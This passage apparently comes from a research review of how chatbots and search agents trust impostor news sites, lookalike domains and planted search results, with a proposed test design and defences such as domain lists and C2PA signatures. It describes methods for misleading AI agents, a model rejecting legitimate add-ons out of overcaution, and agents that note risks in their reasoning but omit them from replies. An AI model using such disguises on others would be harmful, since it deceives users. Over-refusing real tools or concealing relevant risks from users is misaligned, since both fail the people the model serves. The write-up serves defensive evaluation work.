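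Adding any word makes an address longer and perhaps stranger, which could itself change the answer. Chiba and colleagues therefore compared each claim with a control word that had the same number of letters and hyphens but said nothing about safety or approval. They matched "official" with "optional", for instance. If a claim denied a danger, its control also contained a denial, but of something unrelated to security. They then calculated

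gap = alert rate with control words − alert rate with claims.

A positive gap means that the claims reduced alerts, as an impostor would want. The gap depended heavily on the choice of control. In one setting, a claim appeared to cut alerts by 73 points compared with a neutral label, but raised them by 2 points compared with its matched control.

The researchers varied the task wording, the information they gave about the brand and how they displayed the address, which made 18 settings. With 54 addresses per brand, five models and two rounds, this produced 622,080 judgements. The table shows some of the largest effects, all from Llama 3.3 70B with the claims in the registrable domain and the same task wording.

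| Brand and official address supplied | Type of claim | Alerts with control words | Alerts with claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Safety | 90.2% | 44.8% |
| No | Safety | 15.9% | 7.3% |
| No | Approval | 32.3% | 98.0% |

Claims of safety halved the alerts even though the model had the genuine address for comparison. Claims of approval increased the alerts when the model didn't have the genuine address, perhaps because the model associates such words with scams.

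Supplying the genuine address still helped, raising the alert rate for addresses with safety claims from about 7 to 45 percent. The gap also grew, from 9 to 45 points, but only because there were many more alerts that could be lost. A developer who looked only at the gap might wrongly conclude that the genuine address had made things worse.

Other models were much harder to mislead. With the genuine address supplied, safety claims reduced Gemma 3 27B's alerts by at most 1.4 points and gpt-oss-20b's by at most 5.6 points. Without that address, Gemma 3 27B's alerts fell by as much as 50 points.

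An ordinary accuracy test would have missed Llama's weakness. In the setting in the table's first row, Llama flagged every misspelled address that had no added claim or control word, and none of the brands' genuine addresses. Splitting the address into labelled parts didn't reliably fix the problem. It reduced Llama's gap from 45 to 20 points but raised Gemma 3 12B's from 24 to 52.

When asked directly, each model named the official address of 54 to 61 of the 64 brands. But when the prompt didn't include the official address, Llama raised an alert for only 15.9 percent of the misspelled addresses that had control words in place of safety claims. So a model may be able to recall a newspaper's address and still fail to notice a wrong one.

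### Misleading links

In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that browse the web would accept disguised links to malicious sites. They built 61,845 of these links and tested 12 models, most of them now old. Depending on the model, between 32.9 and 99.9 percent of the attacks succeeded, even though the researchers had told the models to watch for attacks. The researchers rewrote disguises that had failed too often, so these rates don't describe ordinary malicious links.

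Among other disguises, the researchers put familiar web addresses in the subdomain, after the slash or in the extra text at the end of a link. They never changed the registrable domain, so a program that compared only that part with the real site's domain would have exposed these imitations. One of the ten scenarios was a daily news service, but the links led to sites from lists of phishing pages, malware and similar threats, none of them a copy of a newspaper.

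### Lookalike addresses of newspapers

No published study appears to have tested whether a model answering a question trusts a web address that imitates a news outlet's. Chiba and colleagues come closest, but their results may not apply to newspapers. They told their models to look for deception, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about German pensions gives it no reason to inspect its sources' addresses. A chatbot might therefore notice fewer fake addresses than a model used as a security filter.

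Most addresses on EU DisinfoLab's Doppelganger list changed only the ending, as in spiegel.ltd. Chiba and colleagues didn't test this kind of imitation, because their addresses misspelled the brand and always ended in .com.

Liao and Cao showed real addresses above a generic masthead. A cloned site has a famous masthead and the wrong address, and they did not test how models respond to that conflict. The result is hard to predict because each cue often outweighed the evidence when tested separately. A model might detect the wrong address, or the familiar name in spiegel.ltd might make the page seem even more credible.

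There is a little evidence on how models treat the addresses of news sites they don't know. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples of a Llama model's ratings of new sites. The model rated gooddaytemple.com low because it had no information about the site, and witneygazette.com medium because the address suggested a local news site for Witney, in Oxfordshire. The researchers say this assumption was wrong, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates the site's credibility as high. These are only two examples, but they suggest that a newspaper-like address can raise a model's rating of an unknown site before the model has read any of its articles.

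## Tests on a simulated web and a design for measuring impersonation

Several research groups have let a model search while controlling what the search returns and adding pages they wrote themselves. They can then compare the model's answers with and without the planted pages. These tests fall between audits of live chatbots, which can't keep the search results constant, and experiments with two short texts, which usually leave out searching.

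None of these tests shows how much looking like a real newspaper helps a planted page, though two of them varied a similar feature.

### Planted pages among search results

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, for example about supplements for type 2 diabetes. A program between the model and the search engine returned up to ten saved Google results at a time. In the test conditions, it replaced the first result, or the first three, with pages promoting an invented product or service. The researchers counted how often the final answer recommended the invented product or service, rather than how often it cited the pages. No model recommended it when the program left the search results unchanged.

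In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended an invented product, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8 percent of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4 percent. The kind of planted material mattered as much as the choice of model.

| Planted material | Average of 13 models | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text worded as an instruction | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text worded as evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
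| A search snippet that doesn't match its page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One source that looks like an institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of sources given to Gemini 3 Flash. It recommended the product in 39 percent of cases after one source from the seemingly independent set, 55 percent after two and 77 percent after three. Extra copies of a single institution's page made almost no difference. Similarly, in the reprint experiment, Llama 3.2 accepted a claim when it came from three outlets but not when one outlet repeated it three times. The researchers found no significant effect of rank, but with only about 44 answers for each position, they could have missed a moderate one.

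An earlier test, *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), added one AI-written page to the end of a list of five real search results. It tested 17 models, now mostly superseded, on 300 questions covering misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful advice and planted instructions. The share of answers showing the page's intended harmful effect ranged from 4.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 90.5 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Misinformation succeeded most often overall.

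The highest rates look worse than they are because Dong and colleagues kept only questions that a small model, Qwen3-8B, had already failed. They kept about 19 percent of the misinformation questions they drafted. This was a sensible way to find hard cases, but the 90.5 percent rate was measured on questions chosen for their difficulty.

The software around a model also affects the result. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from 90.5 to 77.8 percent when it could run its own searches, and to 57.4 percent in a research system that split up the question and searched in several rounds. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the default set-up of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate for the institution-like source from 27 to 59 percent but lowered the rates of two other models. A company that wants to know how its chatbot behaves therefore has to test the whole product.

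Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built a simulated web of 15,476 articles on 77 sites, about people and companies that don't exist. They asked six models 587 questions, and in one condition put a single false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's share of correct answers fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, although the accurate articles were still available and it could keep searching. The false article may have had such a large effect because it made detailed claims in one place, while the true answer had to be pieced together from several articles.

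The last of these tests is about fraud. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites, such as fake shops and investment platforms, along with 53 legitimate sites for comparison. They asked agents running on six models to complete ordinary tasks on these sites. Depending on the model, agents took the step the scam needed, such as making a payment or giving up information, on 11 to 35 percent of the scam sites. On sites that impersonated a brand or an authority, the range was 10 to 23 percent.

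### What the tests changed about the publisher

Dong and colleagues changed the planted page's content, its position and the model that wrote it. Shah and Ozgur compared searches with and without the false article. Neither study was designed to measure what effect the same page would have had under another publisher's name.

Chen and colleagues varied the apparent source by including a condition in which the page seemed to come from an institution or an expert. But the text also differed between conditions, and none of it appeared under the name of an unknown site. The 14.2 percent for the institution or expert page therefore combines the effect of the source with the effect of the text. The researchers also ruled out impersonating real institutions, which was responsible but left cloned sites untested.

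In the cleanest test, Wu and colleagues hid the web address from the agents, and the deception rate rose by only two percentage points. Only 3.2 percent of the answers that warned about a site relied on the address alone. But each scam site was designed to display at least one other warning sign, such as a deposit that didn't count towards the rent, so these results don't establish that agents pay little attention to addresses. On a careful copy of a newspaper, the address may be the only warning sign.

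They also removed fabricated reviews, seals and team pages from some scam sites. Agents then fell for the scams slightly more often, by five points. The fake signs of credibility may have made agents suspicious, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### One article from five sources

The missing test would keep an article the same and change only who seems to have published it. The design below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has run it. Each article would appear in five versions:

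- **Genuine outlet:** a real newspaper's name at its real address.
- **Clone:** the same name and page at a lookalike address.
- **Invented newspaper:** a plausible name at an address of its own.
- **Unknown site:** a name and address that suggest neither news nor expertise.
- **No source:** the text alone.

Each version would carry either a true claim or a false one, and other outlets would either have covered the event or not. This makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 conditions.

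The articles should describe invented local events, so that no model can know the answer from training. The tester decides what happened, and the other outlets always report it accurately, so they confirm true claims and contradict false ones. Without other coverage, a model cannot tell true claims from false ones and should accept both equally often. If it doesn't, the wording probably reveals the answer, and the tester needs to rewrite the articles. The conditions without other coverage also imitate a data void.

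The test has to run in a closed environment. Chen and colleagues sent some follow-up searches to the live web, which worked for invented products but would not work here. A model that searched the real newspaper's site would not find the article, so even the genuine version would look fake. The tester therefore needs a simulated archive for each newspaper that includes the article in the genuine condition and omits it in the clone condition. The model can then check the archive, as a careful reader would. Running the test offline also keeps false stories from appearing in public under a real newspaper's name.

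The lookalike addresses don't need to exist either. Chiba and colleagues made up theirs without registering any, because their models saw only the text of the address. A test of newspapers should also include addresses with the wrong ending, such as spiegel.ltd.

Choosing a neutral name for the unknown site is difficult. In the examples from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, a Llama model treated the name migrationcenter.co.uk as a possible sign of specialist knowledge, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates the site's credibility as low. The tester should first ask several models what they infer from each candidate name, and discard any that sounds like a newspaper, an expert body or a scam.

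The real newspapers should range from famous to obscure, since a model may have learned the address of The New York Times but not that of a small-town daily. Outside researchers could run the test on models that developers offer without a built-in search tool. Finished chatbots would be much harder for them to test because they can't replace the search results. Dong and colleagues left such products out for this reason, but noted that the companies' own testers could use the paper's method.

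### Uplift and discrimination

Two measures would summarise the results. For each version of the article, *acceptance* is the share of answers that treat its claim as fact.

uplift = acceptance of the impersonator − acceptance of the unknown site

discrimination = acceptance of the genuine outlet − acceptance of the clone

Uplift measures how much an impostor gains from its disguise. Each model gets two uplift figures, one for the clone and one for the invented newspaper. Discrimination measures whether the model can tell a real newspaper from a copy. Both measures are clearest when no other outlet has covered the event, because a model that finds a true claim confirmed elsewhere is right to accept it even if a clone also carries it. Unlike the Source-Override Index, neither measure depends on how poorly the researchers sourced the weaker version of an article.

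The table applies the measures to four imaginary models, and all the numbers are invented. Acceptance is in percent, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Genuine outlet | Clone | Invented newspaper | Unknown site | Uplift of clone | Uplift of invented newspaper | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks addresses | 85 | 10 | 30 | 25 | −15 | 5 | 75 |
| Trusts names | 85 | 80 | 55 | 30 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
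| Distrusts everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Believes everything | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that distrusts everything rejects the real newspaper along with both impostors, so its uplift is zero for each impostor. That uplift would look excellent on its own, but the model's discrimination is also zero, which shows that it doesn't distinguish the real newspaper from the impostors. The model that believes everything gets exactly the same scores, so the tester should always publish the acceptance rates too.

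The best uplift for a clone is negative. A site that copies a newspaper's name at another address is almost certainly dishonest, while an unknown site may be honest. A model that notices the copy should therefore trust it less than the unknown site, as the first model does.

High discrimination isn't enough by itself either. A model that accepted 90 percent of claims from genuine outlets, 50 percent from clones and 10 percent from unknown sites would have a respectable-looking discrimination score of 40. But its uplift would also be 40, and the disguise would make a false story five times as likely to be accepted.

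The version without a source serves as a baseline for the unknown site. If a model accepts more claims from the unknown site than from text with no source, then simply having an address gives a page some credibility. This is likely, since all 13 models in the fictional-facts experiments preferred information with a source.

A model can look safe because it rejects too much. In the main test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score and GPT-5.4-mini scored almost the same. The researchers then asked both models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw. With clean search results, Claude rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases, although they are real. GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers to all ten. After the researchers planted three pages about an invented add-on, Claude rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and supplied the command to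 install it.

More cautious agents don't always fail at so many legitimate tasks. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams. The deception rate fell by 24 percentage points, while the completion rate on legitimate sites fell by only 3. This test was easier than telling a newspaper from its clone, though, because none of the scam sites imitated any of the legitimate ones.

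### What 24 answers can show

A small test can't measure either difference well. In NewsGuard's September 2026 audit for Politico, each chatbot gave 24 answers. ChatGPT cited at least one of the partisan sites in 17 of its answers, or 71 percent, based on the rates in Novaknown. Another 24 questions of the same kind would probably have produced a somewhat different share.

A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval, which Shah and Ozgur also use, works well for small samples:

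( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of answers and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 51 to 85 percent for ChatGPT's 17 of 24, from about 31 to 69 percent for Claude's 12 of 24, and from about 15 to 49 percent for Grok's 7 of 24.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is real, so an interval for the difference is a better test. ChatGPT's rate was 21 points higher than Claude's, with an interval from about −6 to +44 points if we treat their answers as separate samples. The audit therefore can't establish that ChatGPT cites such sites more often than Claude. ChatGPT's rate was 42 points higher than Grok's, with an interval from about 13 to 62, so that difference is probably real.

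A score of zero also has a margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of the invented products in 264 attempts, which is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 1.4 percent. The same score in only 24 attempts would have been compatible with a rate of almost 14 percent.

Uplift and discrimination are differences between two rates, so measuring them precisely takes more answers than measuring a single rate. When both rates are near 50 percent, 24 answers per condition give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes 192 answers per condition, and reducing it to 5 points takes 768. Across all 20 conditions, the 5-point margin requires 15,360 answers per model. That number is large but realistic, since Shah and Ozgur collected 11,740 answers from each of their models.

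### Repeated runs and related questions

Asking the same question many times is the easiest way to collect answers. It is partly worthwhile because a model's answer can vary from one run to the next and a live product can change between tests, as Claude's choice of sources did between the two rounds of Washington Post tests that Werdmuller quotes. Shah and Ozgur ran each question ten times in each condition, and Dong and colleagues ran theirs three times.

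But ten answers to one question contain less information than answers to ten questions. A standard formula estimates how many independent answers a set is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ ( 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* )

In this formula, *m* is the number of runs per question and *ρ* measures how alike the answers to the same question are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different questions) to 1 (always the same). If a tester asks 24 questions ten times each and *ρ* is 0.6, the 240 answers give only about as much information as 38 independent ones. Asking new questions would have been much more useful than repeating the same 24.

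Different questions can also be related. NewsGuard's analysts based their questions on the coverage of 12 sites, so some of each chatbot's 24 answers must have concerned the same site. If a chatbot's search tool ranked that site highly, the ranking could have affected several answers at once. The intervals above do not account for this and are probably too narrow.

In the proposed test, many articles would share a newspaper, so hundreds of answers about three newspapers would give a precise result for those three but a poor one for newspapers in general. Chiba and colleagues handled the same problem by treating each brand, rather than each answer, as one unit. Wu and colleagues used a bootstrap, in which they repeatedly drew a new list of websites at random from the original list, recalculated the result each time, and used the spread of the results to get the margin of error. A tester could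 resample newspapers in the same way.

Every article appears in all five versions, so the results for those versions depend on each other. This dependence is helpful because it lets the tester compare acceptance within each article. An unusually believable story raises acceptance of both the genuine outlet and the clone, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference between them. The tester must start a new conversation for each version, or the model will still have the earlier versions in its context.

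### Deciding what counts as acceptance

A chatbot can state a claim as fact, attribute it to the newspaper, call it unconfirmed, reject it or not answer, and the tester should record these responses separately. The hardest case is an answer such as "According to The Guardian, the bridge is closed" when the article came from a clone of the newspaper's site. The chatbot hasn't quite stated the claim as fact, but it has wrongly told the user that The Guardian reported it. The tester should count this as a failure whether or not the bridge is closed.

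Chen and colleagues found that checking only whether a model recommended the product can miss an influence on its answer. They also scored how far each answer moved towards the planted claim, compared with the same model's answer to clean results. When three sources cited one another but the model still didn't recommend the product, 15 percent of the answers had moved substantially. Some of this was probably ordinary variation, because answers also moved that far in 2.5 to 2.7 percent of such cases with hidden text or misleading snippets, which hardly ever worked. That leaves about 12 percent that the planted pages may have influenced.

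Thousands of answers are too many for people to grade by hand, so another model has to do most of the grading. Published checks of this method are fairly encouraging. In *SafeSearch*, two people and a GPT-4.1-mini grader all agreed on 95 percent of 200 answers. When five models graded the same 500 answers, the failure rates they produced ranged from 45.0 to 47.4 percent. These graders had a checklist for each question, which left them little room for judgment.

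A model shouldn't grade its own answers. Chen and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of their answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answers recommended the invented product, the models scored them 0.31 higher than an outside grader did. When the planted pages failed to get the product recommended, the gap was 0.05.

Random grading errors make differences look smaller. If a grader recognises 95 percent of acceptances and wrongly reports acceptance in 5 percent of the other answers, a true uplift of 20 points will appear as 0.90 × 20 = 18 points. Errors that depend on the source are worse because they can create an uplift that doesn't exist. A grader might favour famous newspapers and read a hedged answer that mentions The Guardian as firmer than it is. The tester should therefore replace outlet names and addresses with neutral labels before grading whether an answer accepts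 the claim. The tester should check separately whether the answer names the wrong newspaper, which a simple program can do.

### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently if it realises it is in a test. The evidence from simulated websites is thin. Wu and colleagues told agents that their payments were real and irreversible, and the deception rate changed by only one percentage point. This suggests that the agents weren't careless merely because they thought the money was fake. But the agents may not have believed the message, and a payment is quite different from a question about the news.

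It can also be hard to tell whether a model has detected a fake page or detected a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes warned that the planted pages looked coordinated and answered from the remaining results. A good chatbot should do the same with a real network of fake sites. But a model that had detected a test might give the same answer, and then be less careful with real users.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, the two measures in the proposed test would be affected differently. If the invented events make the model suspicious of every article, acceptance falls for all five versions, and both measures probably shrink towards zero. If the strange address makes the model suspect a test, acceptance falls mainly for the clone, and discrimination would look better than it is in normal use.

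Testers can reduce the problem by placing each article among saved real pages, asking ordinary questions and using planted articles in only a small share of conversations. They can also search the model's written reasoning, where it is available, for remarks about being tested, which can include things its replies leave out. In ScamWorld, 220 deceived agents had noted a specific risk and written a reply with their final action. Of these, 164 mentioned the risk in their reasoning but never in a reply. Searching the reasoning would still catch only some cases, because a model need not write down everything that influences its answer.

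Real impostor sites offer a further check on the simulation's results. When investigators expose a new one, a chatbot company could ask its product about the site's existing pages before news of the exposure spreads. There would be too few cases to estimate uplift or discrimination precisely. But if a model that rejected nearly every clone in the simulation accepted several real ones, its simulated score would clearly overstate its ability to reject impostors.

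## Evidence on ways to check who published a page

A search system can check who published a page without relying on its appearance. It can compare the web address with a list, look up the site's age and owner, or verify a digital signature. Researchers have tested few of these checks with language models, and several would exclude honest new newsrooms along with impostors.

### Lists of genuine addresses

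The simplest check compares the registrable domain in a page's address with the real domain of the outlet named as its publisher. A page published under Der Spiegel's name at spiegel.ltd fails. With a complete list of the imitated outlets and their real domains, this check would have caught every Doppelganger address that EU DisinfoLab published.

An ordinary program should compare web addresses, because language models do it unreliably. In Chiba and colleagues' tests, an exact comparison would have caught every misspelled address that Llama 3.3 70B missed.

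The main drawback is having to keep the list up to date, since newspapers change domains and often own several. The program also has to allow for legitimate reprints, such as the New York Times article on The Straits Times' site.

The program would find only that an invented outlet, such as the Alaska Navigator, isn't on the list. It would find the same for an honest site that opened last month, so the chatbot company has to decide how to treat unlisted sites.

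### Ratings and the objections to them

One option is to use only approved sites. In June, NewsGuard launched a chatbot that answers only from 12,000 sources its staff consider generally reliable, out of more than 36,000 they have rated since 2018 (NewsGuard, 2026). NewsGuard promises that sites posing as local news won't get into the answers. That is plausible, because a new site stays out until somebody approves it, but there appears to be no independent audit of the chatbot.

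A list of banned sites is much harder to maintain. Rating 36,000 sources in eight years is about 12 a day, while whoever created the Kalamazoo Beacon's network registered 36 domains in eight minutes.

Under Reporters Without Borders' Journalism Trust Initiative, outlets document how they operate, and an outside auditor can certify them. The initiative assesses an outlet's procedures rather than scoring its articles. However, a newsroom with three employees may not have time to apply.

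People disagree about which outlets are reliable. Media Bias/Fact Check gives Fox News a low credibility rating, which many of its viewers would dispute. In 2024 NewsGuard cut the New York Times's score from 100 to 87.5 for not separating news clearly enough from opinion. Defenders of ratings can point out that different raters mostly agree. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* cites a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard's ratings and Media Bias/Fact Check's, although two raters can agree because they share a bias.

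Outlets can also appeal their ratings. NewsGuard reversed its unfavourable rating of MailOnline in 2019 after the site objected, though a small paper might find it harder to get its objections considered.

NewsGuard's commercial interest can affect how it presents its findings. In its June announcement, NewsGuard said that leading chatbots spread false claims 35 percent of the time. That figure was from August 2025, and NewsGuard (2026) had reported a newer figure of 28.79 percent in May.

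### What ratings do to a model's answers

A chatbot can use a publisher's rating to discard a page, move it down the search results or warn the model about it. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared all three. The researchers turned fact-checked claims into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. They kept the 611 questions for which GPT-4 found pages on both sides, and looked up the publishers on Media Bias/Fact Check. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from three open models.

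| Use of the rating | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Discard pages from sources with low ratings | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Add the rating to the ranking score | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Describe each source to the model | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Describing the sources helped a little. Discarding pages did almost nothing, and changing the ranking made the answers worse. Ge and colleagues think that ranking by credibility can push out the most relevant page, and that a model sometimes needs a false claim as context for the dispute.

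Even the best result is modest. The correct answer was "no" to 486 of the 611 questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 79.5 percent. On a measure that gives equal weight to true and false claims, describing the sources raised Llama's score from 66.1 to 68.0. The paper's text mentions a 10-point improvement for Llama, but its results don't show one when only the source descriptions change.

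Ratings may have helped so little because Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30 percent of the misleading sources as unreliable. Ge and colleagues also had a model research the outlets that lacked a rating, but this did not clearly improve on the experts' ratings alone.

### Weighting search results by type of source

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simpler system that needs only the type of source. It works in three steps:

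1. The system measures how similar each document is to the question and keeps the 15 closest.
2. It multiplies each similarity by a weight for the type of source. The weights include 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.75 for established news, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.
3. It returns the five documents with the highest scores.

The formula is

score = similarity × weight.

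Suppose a page from the Kalamazoo Beacon has a similarity of 0.80 to a voter's question, and an article from an established local paper has 0.60. Without weights, the Beacon ranks first. If the system labels the Beacon "unknown", its score falls to 0.28, and the real paper ranks first with 0.45. If the system mistakes the Beacon for established news, the Beacon scores 0.60 and ranks first again. The method therefore depends on someone having already identified the impostor.

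The researchers tested the weighting on 120 health documents, including ten they had planted that contained misleading claims. The system returned 50 documents across ten questions. Weighting raised the number of relevant documents from 24 to 36, but reduced the number of planted ones only from 16 to 14. On two questions, the system returned more planted documents with weighting than without it.

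This was an easy test, because the planted documents had truthful labels such as "AI-generated". Documents with falsely upgraded labels were harder to suppress. The experiment also evaluated only the search results, so the gain in relevance doesn't contradict Ge and colleagues' finding that ranking by credibility led to worse answers.

The weights could also hurt honest newcomers. A new local newspaper that the system doesn't recognise would get a weight of 0.35, less than an anonymous user's post.

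*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which doesn't need labels. It estimates each source's reliability by cross-checking it against the others, then chooses an answer by a vote that gives reliable sources more weight. This requires several sources that cover the same subjects, which a city council race may not have. An operation such as Storm-1516 could also exploit the method by publishing the same story on a hundred of its sites, which would appear to confirm one another.

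### Registration dates and owners

A site's age is easy to look up. The partisan sites in Alaska were very new, but the state also had honest new sites when Politico published NewsGuard's audit on September 25, 2026.

| Site | Starting date | Age at the audit's publication | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juneau Independent | Launched June 20, 2025 | 15 months | A local newsroom |
| Homer Independent Press | Launched January 1, 2026 | Almost 9 months | A residents' initiative |
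| Alaska Navigator | Registered March 20, 2026 | 6 months | One Nation |
| Alaska Independent | Registered May 30, 2026 | Almost 4 months | American Independent Media |

A chatbot that ignored sites less than a year old would have avoided both partisan sites, but also the Homer Independent Press (2026), which residents started because their town risked losing its local journalism. A six-month limit would have allowed the Homer site, but also the Navigator, which was a few days over six months old.

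The Juneau Independent is an even stronger argument against an age limit. According to Alaska Public Media's *Juneau Empire writers jump ship for nonprofit Juneau Independent* (2025), nearly all the staff of Juneau's only print newspaper had moved to the new site within about a month of its launch. A one-year limit would have kept their work there out of chatbots' answers until June 2026. Two months later, the Juneau Independent named the groups behind the two partisan sites.

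Ownership distinguishes real outlets from invented ones better than a site's age does. KTOO's *Former Juneau Empire editor launches new, local online newspaper* (2025) names the founder, Mark Sabbatini, who had worked in newspapers for nearly four decades, including at the Los Angeles Times. An invented outlet can also name an editor, but it can't easily fake a long career for that person and reports about them from other newsrooms.

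Finding a newspaper's owner takes more work than finding a date, and NPR never found the owner of the Kalamazoo Beacon. Even when the owner is unknown, shared registration records can show that a supposedly independent newspaper belongs to a group. A search company could look for such groups whenever it adds new sites to its index, so that a chatbot doesn't have to investigate while a user waits.

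### Judging a new site by its articles

A site with no reputation may still have enough articles for a system to assess. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* describes a system that is not given the site's name. For each article, a Llama model judges whether Google results support its facts, whether the text is biased or propagandistic, and whether the headline is honest. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, then combines these judgements into a low, medium or high rating for the site.

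The researchers tested the system on 60 sites with articles newer than the Llama model, including 30 sites that were also newer than the model. The system matched Media Bias/Fact Check's rating for 92 percent of them, compared with 55.7 percent for GPT-5.5, which relied on prior knowledge of the sites. The page's design contributed nothing to the decision tree, and the site's link ranking contributed almost nothing. This suggests that a system can assess a site without the features that impostors copy most easily.

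In a separate check of 91 sites, the system made all 11 of its mistakes on sites with fewer than eight articles. It rated Fox News highly because the dataset contained only one Fox News article, which was neutral and accurate. An impostor could also get a high rating by publishing a few honest articles first.

The Beacon had 16 stories, which would have been enough for the system to rate. But the system rates what a site publishes, not whether the site identifies its owner truthfully. If the Beacon's articles about Sean McCann were accurate, they could get a good rating even though the site was posing as a local newspaper.

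*CrediBench* (2025) finds that predictions of a site's credibility improve when they combine its links, its changes over time and its text. This would help less with a site that is only a few weeks old, because other sites have had little time to link to it.

### Old domains with new owners

Someone can make a new site look older by buying a domain that another organisation has let lapse. James Brockbank, who runs the marketing agency Digitaloft, found ChatGPT citing a gambling site at the former domain of an arts charity. The BBC, CNN and Bloomberg had linked to the charity, and those links still pointed to the domain after the casino promoters took it over.

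Several checks fail when a domain changes hands. Old links still make the site look established, and a web archive may hold years of genuine pages from the previous owner. A favourable rating stays on a list until somebody reviews it. The registration date may not help, because a buyer who acquires a domain before the registry deletes it usually keeps the original date.

Checks for sudden change are more useful. A search system could look for a new owner or server, a gap in the archive or an abrupt switch of subject. It could also give recent articles more weight, as the article-rating system does:

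weight = 1 ÷ (year of newest article − year of this article + 1)

If a new owner starts publishing in 2026, an article left over from 2021 gets a weight of one sixth. The formula makes no difference for a site that is only weeks old, because nearly all its articles are from the same year and get the same weight.

Brockbank also found a casino page hidden on a working law firm's website. The domain, its age and its owner were all genuine, so none of these checks would have raised a warning.

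### Signed images and articles

A publisher can also prove that a file came from it by signing the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include news organisations and technology companies. The publisher's software calculates a fingerprint of the file, attaches it to a record of how the file was made, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint, which won't match the one in the record if somebody has altered the file.

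That first signature identifies the software. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains in its guide to C2PA that a publisher adds a second signature to identify itself. An approved company issues the certificate for this signature after checking the publisher. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers without judging the quality of their journalism. This avoids many of the disputes over ratings, but a verified publisher can still be unreliable.

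A certificate costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a year. Integrating the system with a newsroom's software usually costs more. The standard covers text as well as images and video. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast.

Very few images on news sites carry these credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that its monthly check on July 1, 2026 found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 percent. Six came from OpenAI, which adds credentials to AI-generated images, and four were on IPTC's own site. Adobe and Canva, which make design software, signed the rest. The check found no newsroom among the signers, but it doesn't yet read the second signature, so it could have missed a publisher's name. It also leaves out video.

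A missing signature is therefore almost worthless as evidence. If 0.22 percent of genuine images carry credentials and no fakes do, finding none raises the odds that an image is fake by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.0022) ≈ 1.002.

If a newspaper signed 90 percent of its images, the factor would be 10. Publishers would also have to keep the credentials attached, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

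A valid signature can also mislead. An impostor could copy a signed photograph from a real newspaper and place it beside a false article, and the photograph's signature would still be valid even though the newspaper never published the page. The security analysis *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds that C2PA doesn't bind timestamps securely enough or protect all of a file's metadata, and warns that people could therefore trust false content.

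No published experiment appears to have tested whether signatures improve a chatbot's choice of news sources. If a chatbot receives only plain text, an image's credentials probably won't reach it, so its search system would have to check them first and pass on the result.

### Telling users about the source

A chatbot can also keep a doubtful source and warn the user that it is doubtful. NewsGuard's browser extension does this from outside the chatbot by placing a score beside each link in ChatGPT and Gemini. TASS, the Russian state news agency, gets 15 out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". The full label describes the site's ownership and financing. According to the extension's page at Mozilla, however, its terms forbid research use, which makes independent testing harder.

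In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed news previews to 6,114 people from the audiences of six major outlets in the United States, Britain and Norway. Labels describing an image's origin made the image seem more credible and increased trust in the outlet. The experiment measured opinions about established outlets and didn't test whether a warning makes people reject an impostor.

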